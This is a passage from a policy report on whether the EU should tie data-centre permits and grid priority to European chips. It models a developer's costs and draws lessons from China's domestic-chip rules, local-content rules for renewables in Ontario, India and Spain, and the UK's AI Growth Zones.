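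Pierre Chastanet, who heads the Commission's microelectronics unit, blames the missed target on a massive increase in investment elsewhere and says the first Chips Act at least held the EU's share steady, according to Science|Business. He wants to invest in processors, accelerators and memory, the three kinds of chip that he says data centres need and Europe lacks. The German Marshall Fund instead argues that the EU should stop pursuing advanced chips and strengthen what it already does well.

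A chip-origin condition could help with what the impact assessment calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Foundries build advanced factories where chip design companies will fill them with orders, but the EU has few such companies, partly because they lack large customers at home. Among companies that design chips and outsource the manufacturing, European firms hold less than 1% of the world market. Requiring data centres to buy European accelerators could supply the missing customers, but only if developers accepted the condition.

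### Power chips are easy

Electricity reaches a data centre at thousands of volts, but a processor runs on about one. Power chips lower the voltage in several steps, each of which wastes some energy as heat, so more efficient power chips lower the electricity bill.

Infineon in Germany and the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics make power chips. According to the Commission's impact assessment, STMicroelectronics' campus in Catania, Sicily, is now the world's largest plant for silicon carbide, a material that withstands higher voltages and temperatures than ordinary silicon. European factories also make control chips in large quantities on 40 to 90 nanometre processes, which are old but adequate. The German Marshall Fund expects data centres, and the new grid capacity they need, to raise demand for power chips of this kind.

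Companies often send European power chips abroad, mostly to Asia, for packaging and assembly into modules. A condition that counted only chips completed in the EU would exclude some of these chips.

### The developer's sum

A developer should accept a chip-origin condition when

months saved × value of a month + lower charges and support > extra cost + lost computing.

Rearranging this gives the break-even delay, which is the number of months the benefit would have to save before the condition was worth accepting:

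break-even delay = (extra cost + lost computing − lower charges and support) ÷ value of a month.

The hypothetical site below has a 100-megawatt grid connection and rents out its accelerators. Some inputs follow from figures given earlier and others are plausible assumptions, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 77 MW | The UK's efficiency target of 1.3 |
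| Accelerators | 40,000 | Assumes 1.9 kW each, with a share of the server and network |
| Equipment | €3.2 billion, lasting five years | Assumes €80,000 per accelerator |
| Building | €0.8 billion, lasting 20 years | Jones Day's €200 billion, spread over 24 GW of new EU capacity |
| Income | €82 million a month | Assumes €4 per accelerator-hour, with customers renting 70% of the hours |
| Running costs | €10 million a month | Assumes €100 per MWh for electricity, plus staff and maintenance |

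The assumed equipment and building costs total €100,000 per accelerator. The EU's seven AI gigafactories have a budget of about €30 billion for 220,000 to 600,000 chips, which works out to between €50,000 and €136,000 per chip, so the assumption is in the right range.

The equipment costs about €53 million a month over its life and the building about €3 million. After these and running costs, the site has a surplus of roughly €15 million a month before interest and tax, which is the value of getting permits a month sooner. The developer does not lose the full €82 million by waiting, because it has not yet ordered the accelerators and will still get their whole working life once the site opens.

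**European power chips.** Suppose the site needs €16 million of power chips, 0.5% of its equipment budget, and European ones cost 20% more. The condition would add about €3 million without affecting the computing. The benefit would cover that cost if it saved the developer six days. If the developer's usual suppliers already use Infineon parts, the condition adds only paperwork.

If a fifth of the accelerators must be European, the developer has to install 8,000 of them. These are assumed to match American ones in price and power use but do half the work. The site therefore loses 10% of its output, worth €8.2 million a month, or about €490 million over five years. Adapting and testing software might cost another €20 million. The total is about €510 million, and the break-even delay is 34 months.

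The answer depends heavily on how good the European accelerators are:

| Condition | Lost output | Cost over five years | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| European power chips | None | €3 million | 6 days |
| 20% European accelerators, 80% as fast | 4% | €215 million | 14 months |
| 20% European accelerators, half as fast | 10% | €510 million | 34 months |
| 20% European accelerators that nobody rents | 20% | €1 billion | 67 months |

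If VSORA's own benchmark were representative, the European accelerators would increase the site's output and the condition would cost nothing, but a developer would then have good reason to buy them anyway. A condition might still help by overcoming a first large customer's doubts about an unfamiliar supplier, though a smaller trial would do that more cheaply.

The rental price matters almost as much as the speed. At €5 an hour, the monthly surplus rises to about €36 million and the break-even delay for half-speed accelerators falls to 18 months. At €3.50, the surplus is only €5 million and the break-even delay exceeds 90 months. Developers would therefore accept strict conditions most readily during a boom, when each month of operation earns more, and refuse them in a weak market.

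### Why the middle is hard to find

On the assumptions used earlier in this report, an acceleration zone might save up to 27 months, which is probably an overestimate. Even if a government made the whole saving conditional on using European chips, a developer would turn down the half-speed accelerators, though it would accept chips that ran at 80% of the speed. But CADA as drafted gives the zone's faster permits to everyone, so using European chips saves no time, and only financial support could make up the cost.

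Lower network charges would make little difference. If the site paid €20 per megawatt-hour to use the grid and ran at full power, halving that charge would save about €9 million a year, or €44 million over five years. This would cut the break-even delay for half-speed accelerators from 34 months to 31.

A grant could be large enough to make meeting the condition worthwhile. The smaller AI gigafactories can each receive up to €1 billion of public money, and a consortium might well accept a €510 million cost to get it. But about half the grant would then go towards covering that cost, leaving less to build the data centre.

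Grid priority is the only benefit that could make a strict condition attractive without a large grant. A developer in a congested area might gain five years by moving up the queue, worth €900 million at €15 million a month. Priority would be worth even more to a developer that had already bought its accelerators, because idle machines lose value and each month of delay would cost it about €70 million in lost income, net of running costs. The grid priority that Reuters reported from the drafts of CADA could therefore have changed what developers buy, whereas the published text gives them little reason to choose European accelerators.

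Article 14 weakens the incentive further, because a developer can get the strategic-project label without using European accelerators. A battery that the grid operator needs would count towards the label and might earn the developer money. European accelerators would probably be the most expensive way to qualify, so hardly any developers would choose them for the label alone.

A condition that is harder to meet than the one on power chips, but still worth accepting, would need a careful measure of the European share. If the rule counted accelerators by number, the developer could keep its 40,000 American ones and add 10,000 of Axelera's 45-watt Europa cards. A fifth of its accelerators would then be European, but they would use only 0.45 megawatts, less than 1% of the site's power for computing. Counting by purchase price would prevent this, but it would also reward suppliers for charging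 more. Measuring performance on a common set of tasks would be fairer, and the Commission's testing platform could supply the method. However, the platform will not finish evaluating its first complete racks until about 2029.

At a colocation site, the condition also has to be worthwhile for both the landlord and its tenants. The landlord would benefit from opening sooner, but the tenants would lose the computing. They would ask for lower rent or choose a building whose owner had not accepted the condition. A landlord could offer European power chips without asking its tenants, since it buys much of the electrical equipment itself. It could promise European accelerators only if it had already signed a tenant willing to use them.

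## What happened where governments tied benefits to domestic equipment?

Domestic suppliers often sold more, and buyers or taxpayers paid for it. China has gone furthest in applying such rules to AI chips, and its own accelerators have taken a large part of the home market. But American export controls also helped Chinese chipmakers, and the sales figures don't show how much of the gain came from the rules. Energy offers better evidence because India held solar auctions with and without a domestic-equipment rule in parallel. Few countries that tried such rules for wind and solar power went on to build a strong export industry.

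### China's rules for data centres

In August 2025 the Chinese authorities reportedly told data-centre operators to buy at least 50% of their chips from domestic manufacturers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, describes guidance in November that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

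The guidance could cover most of the sector, because most Chinese data centres have received state funding. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of it for AI data centres in government tenders since 2021. However, the sources didn't name the regulators or know whether the order applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the measure as in force, but its entry dates from the day the news broke, so it is poor evidence of what regulators did afterwards.

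The order stopped at least one project before construction began. A private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips at a site in a northwestern province, and put the project on hold. The 30% threshold also affected projects already under way. A developer who had already installed foreign accelerators had to remove them, and would then have to find replacements while every other state-funded project wanted the same domestic chips.

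### Half-price electricity

China has also used a bonus. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that local governments had increased subsidies for some of the largest data centres, cutting their electricity bills by up to half if they used domestic chips. Provinces with many data centres, such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, offered the discounts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Technology companies had complained to regulators about the running costs of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, the domestic suppliers they had to turn to after Beijing restricted purchases from Nvidia.

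Those complaints help explain the size of the discount. Wccftech, a hardware news site, repeats the Financial Times's figure that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If that means 30% to 50% less computing for each unit of electricity, the same work takes between 1.4 and 2 times as much power. Halving the electricity bill brings the running cost to between 70% and 100% of the H20's. The full discount therefore offsets the extra electricity cost, but leaves little or nothing to pay for adapting software or buying more chips to do the same work.

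Trivium China (2025), a research firm, explains that Beijing can offer this discount because China has plenty of cheap power, which it can use to make up for its lack of advanced chips. If a European government copied the discount in places where projects wait years for a grid connection, chips that need up to twice the electricity would use up scarce grid capacity.

The discount would also be too small to make the half-speed accelerators discussed in the previous section worth buying. At the hypothetical 100-megawatt site, halving the electricity price would save about €3.7 million a month at full power, less than half the income the operator would lose by using those accelerators.

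### What Chinese buyers did next

The research firm IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market. Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000, giving it 28%. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, and Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon had 12% between them. With smaller makers included, Chinese companies now hold more than half the market, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

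IDC's percentages imply that Nvidia had nearly two-thirds of the market a year earlier and that total shipments grew by only about 5% in between. Chinese chips therefore mostly replaced Nvidia's and added little to the number installed. Shipment counts can't show whether computing power grew faster than that, because a small chip for running finished models counts the same as a large one for training.

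These figures conflict with Nvidia's statement in November 2025 that its share of the Chinese market was zero. Nvidia may have meant its current sales of AI chips, while IDC may count chips that arrive by other routes. IDC did not specify whether its total includes the B200 and B300, which smugglers bring into China despite a US ban. The Jakarta Post described the B200 and H200 as widely available through the grey market in late 2025.

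Huawei's growth can't all be credited to Beijing's rules. Washington limited what Nvidia could sell, and Beijing required Chinese companies to seek approval before importing even the permitted models. Both measures reduced the supply of Nvidia chips in the same months, and there is no comparable case without Beijing's rules that would help separate their effects. The data show only that the combination worked quickly once domestic suppliers had products to sell.

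The policy worked less well for training the most advanced models, which Nvidia still dominates, according to Li's headline. The growth came from accelerators other than GPUs, which include chips for running trained models. Shipments of these rose by nearly 80%, and four Chinese companies made 95% of them. IDC lists government agencies, internet companies and telecoms providers among the buyers. Developers used to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch, even where the Chinese hardware rivals some of Nvidia's products.

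Companies can also avoid the rules. One that trains its models on smuggled chips in a privately funded data centre may escape inspection, and one that rents Nvidia accelerators abroad is not covered, because the rules apply only to data centres in China. Stricter domestic rules give companies more reason to do either.

Supply is the other limit. American sanctions on chipmaking equipment have held back advanced production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, so buyers can't always get the domestic chips they are ordered to buy. Even so, China was in a far better position to tie benefits to domestic chips than the EU would be. Huawei alone shipped more than half a million accelerators in six months, while the EU's planned pilot purchase would cover about 750.

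Excluding a foreign supplier can also be hard to reverse. In 2023 Beijing banned products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, in critical infrastructure. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron had decided to leave China's server-chip market, so private buyers lost a supplier too.

### American tariffs that spare data centres

The United States also depends on foreign factories for its accelerators, and it has avoided making its own data centres pay tariffs on them. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national-security grounds. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff applies to a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced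 AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among them and lists exemptions for American data centres, research, start-ups and repairs.

This is close to the reverse of a chip-origin condition, because the exemption depends on where the chip is installed. A chip made in Taiwan escapes the tariff if a data centre in Texas installs it. The hypothetical site illustrates the reason. A 25% tariff on all of its equipment would add €800 million to the €4 billion project, and no American factory could replace the Taiwanese one in time to avoid the tariff.

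*U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232*, by the customs broker GHY, mentions possible broader tariffs with an offset programme that would reward domestic manufacturing. Such a programme would tie a benefit to chip origin, but the tariff as it took effect in January provides no evidence on whether that works.

### Ontario's guaranteed price

Governments have much more experience applying such rules to wind turbines and solar panels. In 2009 Ontario, Canada, offered developers a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for renewable electricity, if they bought part of their equipment locally. Larger wind farms had to source 25% of project cost in the province, rising to 50% in 2012, and the requirement for solar reached 60% in 2011, according to Sustainable Prosperity's 2012 policy brief *Domestic Content Requirements for Renewable Energy Manufacturing*. Each component made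 in Ontario earned a set percentage, and developers had to submit a plan showing how these would add up to the required share.

The condition attracted factories. Together with C$110 million in public money for four plants, it brought a C$7 billion investment from Samsung. The provincial government claimed 20,000 new jobs, and Farrell, who supported the policy, wrote of 43,000 promised jobs and dozens of planned plants. But ConstructConnect reported the auditor's finding that about 30,000 of the more than 50,000 jobs the government expected were probably construction jobs lasting one to three years.

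Developers complained of paperwork and of the time it took to find suppliers. Local factories couldn't deliver enough components on schedule, which delayed projects. Manufacturers wanted to know that the tariff would last long enough to pay for a new plant, but it didn't last that long in its original form. Ontario announced in December 2013 that it would scrap the local requirement, after Japan and the EU objected at the World Trade Organization, according to PV Tech's *Ontario eliminates renewables' domestic content requirement* (2013).

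The cost of the local rule alone is unclear. The Auditor General of Ontario (2011) found that the tariff's higher prices, offered partly to encourage a domestic industry, would add about C$220 million a year to electricity costs. A later audit, reported by Global News, put the extra cost of wind and solar contracts at C$9.2 billion compared with the previous scheme. Both figures reflect the higher prices paid across the whole programme. An estimate of the solar rule's effect alone found 9,000 fewer jobs and C$2 billion less investment, but The Electricity Forum's *Solar rules will hurt Ontario* reports that a group of manufacturers led by Japan's Mitsubishi Electric paid for the estimate.

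Sustainable Prosperity's brief explains how a local-content rule can destroy jobs. If the government fixes the price of electricity and local equipment costs more, the developer pays the difference. The least profitable projects then drop out, along with the jobs in building and running them. In an auction for a fixed amount of power, developers can instead pass the cost on in their bids. CADA's strategic-project label is more like the fixed price. Its value to a developer doesn't rise with the price of European chips, so fewer developers would seek it if those chips were expensive.

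### India's parallel auctions

India provides the cleanest test. Between 2014 and 2017, the central government auctioned solar power contracts, and some auctions required developers to use only Indian cells and panels. Companies could bid in both kinds. In *The short-term costs of local content requirements in the Indian solar auctions*, Probst, Anatolitis and colleagues compared 277 bids from 85 companies in 28 auctions.

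A simple comparison of prices would mislead, because Indian companies with their own panel factories were more likely to enter the restricted auctions. The study estimated how likely each kind of company was to enter and corrected the prices for it. It also adjusted for the year, since panel prices were falling fast. Adjusting for the year reduces the estimated increase in winning bids under the rule from about a fifth to 6%.

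Panels made up 42% of the cost of a project, so if nothing else differed between the projects, a 6% difference in the price of power implies that Indian panels cost about 14% more (0.14 × 0.42 ≈ 0.06). The government paid the difference, at $69 million to $88 million per gigawatt. Developers built 97% of the projects under both kinds of auction, so the rule didn't cause them to abandon more projects, though the study did not compare how long the projects took.

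These costs were modest, but Indian manufacturers gained little. Annual panel production rose from 0.2 to 0.8 gigawatts between 2014 and 2017, but imports grew faster, and the Indian share of the market fell from about 12% to 8%. Exports did not increase. Indian factories cut their prices by about 60%, but foreign factories did the same, so the 14% price gap remained.

Probst and colleagues find the growth in production hard to explain without the rule. Scheifele, in *Can local content requirements in solar auctions promote domestic innovation and production?*, is more sceptical and has the better method for this question. Scheifele matched companies in the restricted auctions with similar companies outside them and compared how their patents and sales changed. Neither taking part in the auctions nor winning them had an effect on patents or sales, up to three years after the rule ended. Scheifele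 attributes this to weak competition and too little extra demand. The restricted contracts that Probst and colleagues analysed totalled 0.8 gigawatts over three years, while India imported 9.3 gigawatts of panels in a single year.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of the Domestic Content Criteria in India's Solar Mission* (Shrimali, 2014) examined about 250 plants from an earlier round of the Indian scheme and found that the first, weaker version of the rule did increase the use of domestic crystalline silicon panels. But the rule left out thin-film panels, a different technology, so developers could import those and still comply. Article 14 does not define "chips", which would leave a similar gap by letting developers comply through power components.

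India still ties some solar support to domestic equipment, and the higher costs persist. Mercom India's *India's DCR Solar Push Is Creating a Cost and Supply Crunch* reports a widening price gap, scarce domestic cells and delayed projects. The article is a trade publication's account of a market in transition and has no comparison group.

The United States has tried a milder design. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a wind or solar project could earn a larger tax credit if it used American steel and a set share of the cost of its manufactured parts was domestic. Developers who preferred imported panels could still claim the ordinary credit. The larger credit was a bonus, like CADA's label, but it had a defined threshold and a known cash value. Its effect on manufacturing is hard to isolate because the same law also paid factories directly to make panels in the United States, and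 tariffs raised the price of Asian panels.

### What the successful countries had

Two cross-country studies disagree about Canada. *The Impact of Local Content Requirements on the Development of Export Competitiveness* (Scheifele, Bräuning and Probst, 2022) compared each country that introduced a rule with a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble it. Only China and Spain gained significant exports, both in wind power. *Does policy design matter for the effectiveness of local content requirements?* (Eicke, 2025) used the same data to sort 27 cases by the conditions present in each, and counted a case as a success if exports were higher four years after the rule began. That test is easier to pass, since exports might have risen without the rule.

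| Scheme | Domestic share required | What it unlocked | Higher exports after four years (Eicke) | Significant gain over the synthetic twin (Scheifele and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, wind | 70% | Regional permission to develop wind farms | Yes | Yes |
| China, wind | 40%, later 70% | Government approval of projects | Yes | Yes |
| Ontario, wind and solar | 25% to 60% | Guaranteed price | Yes, for Canada | No |
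| India, solar | All cells and panels | Contracts in restricted auctions | No | No |

Spain is the nearest precedent for using permits to favour local equipment. Several of its regional governments refused concessions to wind farms that did not use local equipment, and Sustainable Prosperity reports that the policy is widely thought to have made Gamesa one of the world's ten largest turbine makers. Spain's solar industry had no such rule and imported most of its equipment.

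A country's existing industry seems to matter most. Scheifele and colleagues found that the countries that broke into export markets already sold related goods, such as electronics in the case of solar panels. Eicke similarly found that every success had either a modest domestic-content requirement, below roughly half, or an economy that already made a wide range of complex products. The failures that Eicke could explain all had high requirements, up to 100% for solar in Malaysia. Spain succeeded with a 70% requirement because it had the engineering companies to meet it.

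Local-content rules need large and lasting demand to work. India's restricted auctions were too small, and Ontario's rule lasted only about four years. China's wind manufacturers also had cheap land, low-interest loans and preferential contracts from state power companies, so their success can't be credited to the local-content rule alone.

There is less evidence that support should fall over time. China raised its domestic-content requirement for wind turbines from 40% to 70% as its factories improved, then dropped it in 2009, when most turbines exceeded it. This may have been good design, but governments can also drop a rule most easily where the industry has already succeeded. Probst and colleagues note that in several countries the weaker manufacturers closed only after such rules ended, which suggests that the rules had been keeping them in business.

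Economists often also recommend export discipline, in which a government supports only companies that win customers abroad. Neither cross-country study can test whether this works, because both use exports to measure success. Denmark and Germany came closest to it in wind power. They offered cheap loans for projects that used domestic equipment, and export credit for turbines sold to poorer countries.

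The EU would do well on some of these conditions. Its economy is complex, and Article 14 is not restrictive because it sets no minimum share. But Europe's related industries make power electronics and chips for cars, which are quite different from large accelerators, and CADA does not guarantee European chipmakers any volume of orders. In *The Economics of "Buy-European"*, Wolf (2026) studied the Commission's proposed EU-origin criteria for clean technology and warns that although demand created by such rules can help manufacturers grow, it also draws workers and capital away from industries that already export successfully.

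### How far a solar panel resembles an accelerator

Solar panels are easy to substitute. A more expensive Indian panel with the same rating can produce the same electricity and needs no new software. The buyer loses only the price difference, so a 6% increase can cover the whole cost to the Indian government. A European accelerator could also reduce its owner's rental income, so the Indian figure is best treated as a minimum for Europe.

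Equipment also makes up a larger share of the cost of an AI data centre than of a solar project. At the hypothetical site, it is 80% of the investment. If European accelerators and servers matched the American ones exactly but cost 14% more, as Indian panels did, the project would cost 11% more, nearly twice the increase in India.

Catching up is also harder in AI chips than in solar panels. A new panel factory can buy its production equipment from established suppliers, which helps to explain how Indian companies matched the fall in world prices. A company making AI accelerators needs a leading-edge foundry that takes outside orders, and the EU has none. In China, SMIC's shortage of equipment has limited chip supply despite a huge protected market.

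Accelerators do have two features that favour a domestic rule. Operators replace them every few years, whereas a solar farm keeps its panels for about 25, so a government could start with a small domestic share and raise it at each replacement, as China did with wind turbines. A chip's software also improves as more people use it and report its faults, so early orders can make the product better for later buyers, which solar panels did not need. If China's rules give Huawei a lasting benefit, it will probably come from these software improvements, and the test will be whether model developers choose to train on its chips without being told to.

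## What have fast-track zones delivered, and what did they cost local people?

The UK's AI Growth Zones, the nearest existing equivalent of the zones CADA would create, have so far produced large investment announcements and a few financed projects, but no measured cut in permit times. In the best-documented zone, the developer had planning permission before the government designated the zone. People living near the sites had almost no part in choosing them and can expect few permanent jobs.

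### Five zones in Britain

The British government launched its AI Growth Zones in January 2025. Each must be able to support at least 500 megawatts of data centres. Developers inside get priority for grid connections, help with electricity prices in eligible areas and, in England, easier planning rules. English councils also keep all the extra revenue from business rates, a local tax on commercial property, for 25 years, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* Developers still apply for their own planning permission, so the zones test the effect of priority and political backing, but not CADA's idea of issuing permits in advance.

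UK ministers have named five zones. In a November 2025 statement to Parliament, they promised 3,450 jobs for the one in North Wales. More is documented about the other four.

| Zone | Announced | Promise | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | Room for at least 500 MW | One relevant planning permission in the district during 2025 |
| North East England (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | September 2025 | 1.1 GW at Blyth within six years, up to 5,000 jobs | Blyth due to open in 2028, OpenAI's project at Cobalt Park on hold |
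| South Wales (Newport to Bridgend) | November 2025 | £10 billion, at least 5,000 jobs | One cloud company has agreed to install equipment at Newport |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | January 2026 | 500 MW, more than 3,400 jobs | £300 million raised to expand one data centre and build another |

In May 2026 the minister Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that private companies had committed over £28 billion to the zones (*AI Growth Zones*, 2026). Dods points out that such totals are mostly commitments and forecasts, and very little of the money has yet produced working computers.

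Lanarkshire allows the most direct comparison of promise and result. The Scottish developer DataVita plans 500 megawatts there. It runs two smaller data centres in the Glasgow area that together draw about 25 megawatts from the grid, according to Arab48's *اسكتلندا* (2026), an Arabic account of a Guardian investigation. The £300 million package, which includes a £202 million state-backed guarantee, will pay for construction (Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026)), but it is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion ministers announced.

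DataVita also promised its own wind and solar farms, with enough output to export surplus power to the grid, according to Data Centre & Network News' *DataVita's North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone*. The Guardian saw estimates that the renewables would need 40 to 100 square kilometres of land, but DataVita's planning applications covered about two. The planned capacity also looks too small. Around 800 megawatts of wind at 30% of maximum output and 400 megawatts of solar at 10% would average 280 megawatts, well short of what 500 megawatts of busy data centres would use. DataVita replied that delivery depends on commercial agreements, planning and the grid connection.

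In the North East, OpenAI was due to take up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 in a project called Stargate UK. In April it put the project on indefinite hold, citing energy costs and regulatory uncertainty, according to Bdaily's *OpenAI decision a wake-up call for our tech plans* (2026). Asked about this, the AI minister said that energy pricing had not changed since the zone's announcement (Narayan, 2026, *AI Growth Zones*). That may be a fair defence against the charge that the government changed the terms, but it also means the zone had not removed the obstacle of energy costs.

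### Would the projects have come anyway?

A zone should be credited only with what would not have happened without it, which British officials call additionality. Dods concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to show how much of the activity would have happened anyway.

Most of the Blyth project would probably have gone ahead without the zone. The government promised over 4,000 jobs from the data centres in September 2024, before any zone existed. Planners approved ten large data centres in March 2025. The developer applied for permission for the first phase that August, according to Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East*, and the government announced the zone in September. EuropeanPowell (2026) concludes in *Zoned by the Applicants* that the designation "renamed an existing project". EuropeanPowell is a long-standing critic of special zones and advised on the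 report that the article summarises, but the dates do not depend on the article.

The designation could still matter to Blyth later, because a campus that wants 1.1 gigawatts needs a great deal of grid work, and priority could bring that forward. The government also announced up to £20 billion of further investment, which no investor had committed. In reply to a freedom of information request, its officials later described the figure as an estimate of what it would take to use the site's electricity supply.

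The planning figures are just as hard to interpret. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports counts of relevant permissions that Search Acumen, a property-data firm, compiled through freedom of information requests. South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham, granted eight in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025, the year Culham became a zone. North Tyneside, which includes Cobalt Park, went from four in 2024 to ten in 2025, though many of those projects were in the planning system before September. The numbers are tiny, many of the applications are minor, and developers may still be preparing larger ones, so neither South Oxfordshire's fall nor North Tyneside's rise can be attributed to the zones.

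National data give a rough benchmark. The consultancy Barbour ABI counted 173 data-centre projects in the British pipeline in September 2026, up from 114 in March, with total capacity rising from 10 to over 14 gigawatts (ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт*). Of these, 82 are around London and along the M4 motorway, mostly far from any zone, up from 52 in March. Scotland's pipeline capacity grew faster, from 0.9 to 2.4 gigawatts, but one Scottish developer, ILI Group, is planning three sites totalling about 1.5 gigawatts, which could explain the whole rise. Barbour ABI also changed its counting method slightly between the two dates.

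A better test would compare designated sites with similar ones that narrowly missed out. One possible candidate is Teesworks, a former steelworks site in Redcar, which the government left out of the North East zone amid a dispute with BP over a hydrogen plant planned for the same land. The dispute had little to do with demand for data centres, so development there could indicate how Blyth would have fared without zone status. However, one pair of sites would be weak evidence, and the dispute itself would slow Teesworks down.

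Even the projects a zone attracts may only have moved from elsewhere in the country. Critics made this complaint about Britain's earlier enterprise zones, which offered tax breaks to companies in poor areas, and Dods cites a review that found mixed evidence on whether residents benefited. In *AI Growth Zones*, the consultancy SQW thinks displacement is less of a worry for data centres because few places can host large ones. That is plausible for land, but a project that moves up the queue for a grid connection pushes others back.

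### Have permits become faster anywhere?

Search Acumen's figures count permissions but don't show how long each one took. The only measured improvement comes from Spanish renewable energy. In 2022 Spain simplified environmental assessments for projects that met certain criteria, and the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies and investors, estimated that this halved permit times. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe*, the submission that proposed special computing zones to the Commission, relies on this estimate as a precedent. But the Spanish change was not confined to zones, so it supports simplifying the ordinary procedure everywhere at least as well as it supports creating special zones.

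The same submission also weakens the case for large time savings. Besides the 48 months cited earlier, it gives current permitting times of 24 months or more in most EU countries. If the ordinary route takes 24 months, the zone's saving in the 100-megawatt example falls from up to 27 months to three.

EU law already has zones similar to CADA's. The 2023 revision of the Renewable Energy Directive gave countries until February 2026 to designate "acceleration areas" for wind, solar and other renewables. Onshore projects inside them should generally get their permits within 12 months. Projects that follow the environmental rules set for the area normally skip their own impact assessment after a short screening. CADA offers no shortcut as strong, and a data centre in one of its zones might still need a full assessment. In an area designated at the deadline, the earliest 12-month limits expire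 in February 2027, and construction will then take years.

France has tried a lighter version of these zones. In February 2025 its government named 35 sites that it considered ready for data centres. Listing a site can spare developers the search for land and a strong power line, which may help them as much as a quicker permit. But the number of listed sites doesn't show whether the scheme speeds up projects. Judging that would require comparing when developers applied, received permits and started building on listed sites and on similar unlisted ones.

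### Approving the zone before the building

Zone-wide assessment moves the public's main chance to object to an earlier stage. This can help residents, because they can still argue for another site. By the time they comment on a single building, the developer has usually bought the land and the argument is about how to soften the effects.

Assessing a whole zone at once also lets a government set a combined limit for effects that add up across sites. Three data centres that each produce 40 decibels at the nearest house produce about 45 together, so each could meet a noise limit that the group exceeds. The same can happen when three sites draw on one aquifer.

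The disadvantage is that residents have to comment on buildings before anyone has designed them. They won't know who the operator will be, how many diesel generators it will install or whether its cooling will use water. Few people attend a consultation about an industrial estate when no specific building has been proposed. By the time one is proposed and they take an interest, the baseline permit may have settled most of what they want to discuss.

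Britain handled the early stage badly. *Zoned Out* (Spotlight on Corruption, October 2026) covers two years of ministers' and senior officials' meetings on data centres. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of the ministerial meetings with outside groups. Ministers met no environmental organisations and only two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas. The campaign group found no national public consultation on the zones and no independent local consultation where the government chose sites. Developers ran their own consultations with residents. One sent 115,000 leaflets in the North East, and another asked people in Bridgend why they thought data centres were important to Wales.

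Meeting records leave out informal contact and junior officials' work with councils, so local authorities may have had more influence than the figures suggest. CADA's formal requirements for consultation would also be stronger. Governments would have to involve local and regional authorities and would normally consult the public on the environmental assessment, but they would not have to change anything in response.

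Skipping assessment can also hurt developers. In the UK, large data centres can now ask a minister instead of the council for consent, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* that most new capacity will bypass local planning. But opponents can still go to court. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) uses a recent Buckinghamshire case to warn clients that a court may quash a permission that relies on voluntary environmental promises instead of a full assessment and enforceable conditions. Under CADA, a ruling that struck down a baseline permit would jeopardise every project that depended on it.

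### Bills, water and noise

Data centres use about 2.5% of the UK's electricity, and the House of Commons Library's *Data centres: planning policy, sustainability, and resilience* (2026) reports that their consumption should quadruple by 2030. Whether this raises other people's bills depends on who pays for the new lines. Suppose a network company spends £200 million on a substation and cables for a data centre and recovers the cost over 20 years. If the data centre is built and pays its share, its charges cover the work and may help pay for the older network. If the developer abandons the project, a million remaining customers each pay £10 a year, before interest. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) was describing the second case when she complained that the cost of improvements goes to "the consumers of the utility".

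Building early for a zone increases this risk because no customer has signed yet. Zones also reduce it, because if one developer drops out, another can use the same substation. A line built to an isolated field is much less likely to be reused.

Water use depends mostly on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but consumes water. At an assumed 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, a 100-megawatt site with 77 megawatts of computing running at full power would use about 1.2 billion litres a year. DataVita plans closed loops, which recirculate water and consume almost none but usually need more electricity in warm weather. They suit cool, wet Lanarkshire but would cost more to run in southern Spain, where saving water matters more.

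Noise comes from cooling fans, which run all the time, and from backup generators during tests and power cuts. A shortage of grid capacity can make the noise much worse. Under the UK's Data Centre Covenant, the most strategic sites may generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Neighbours would then live beside a small power station, possibly for years, because the site opened before it was connected.

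### Four hundred permanent jobs

According to the Commons Library, the £10 billion Blyth campus should create 400 full-time jobs on site, which works out to one job for every £25 million.

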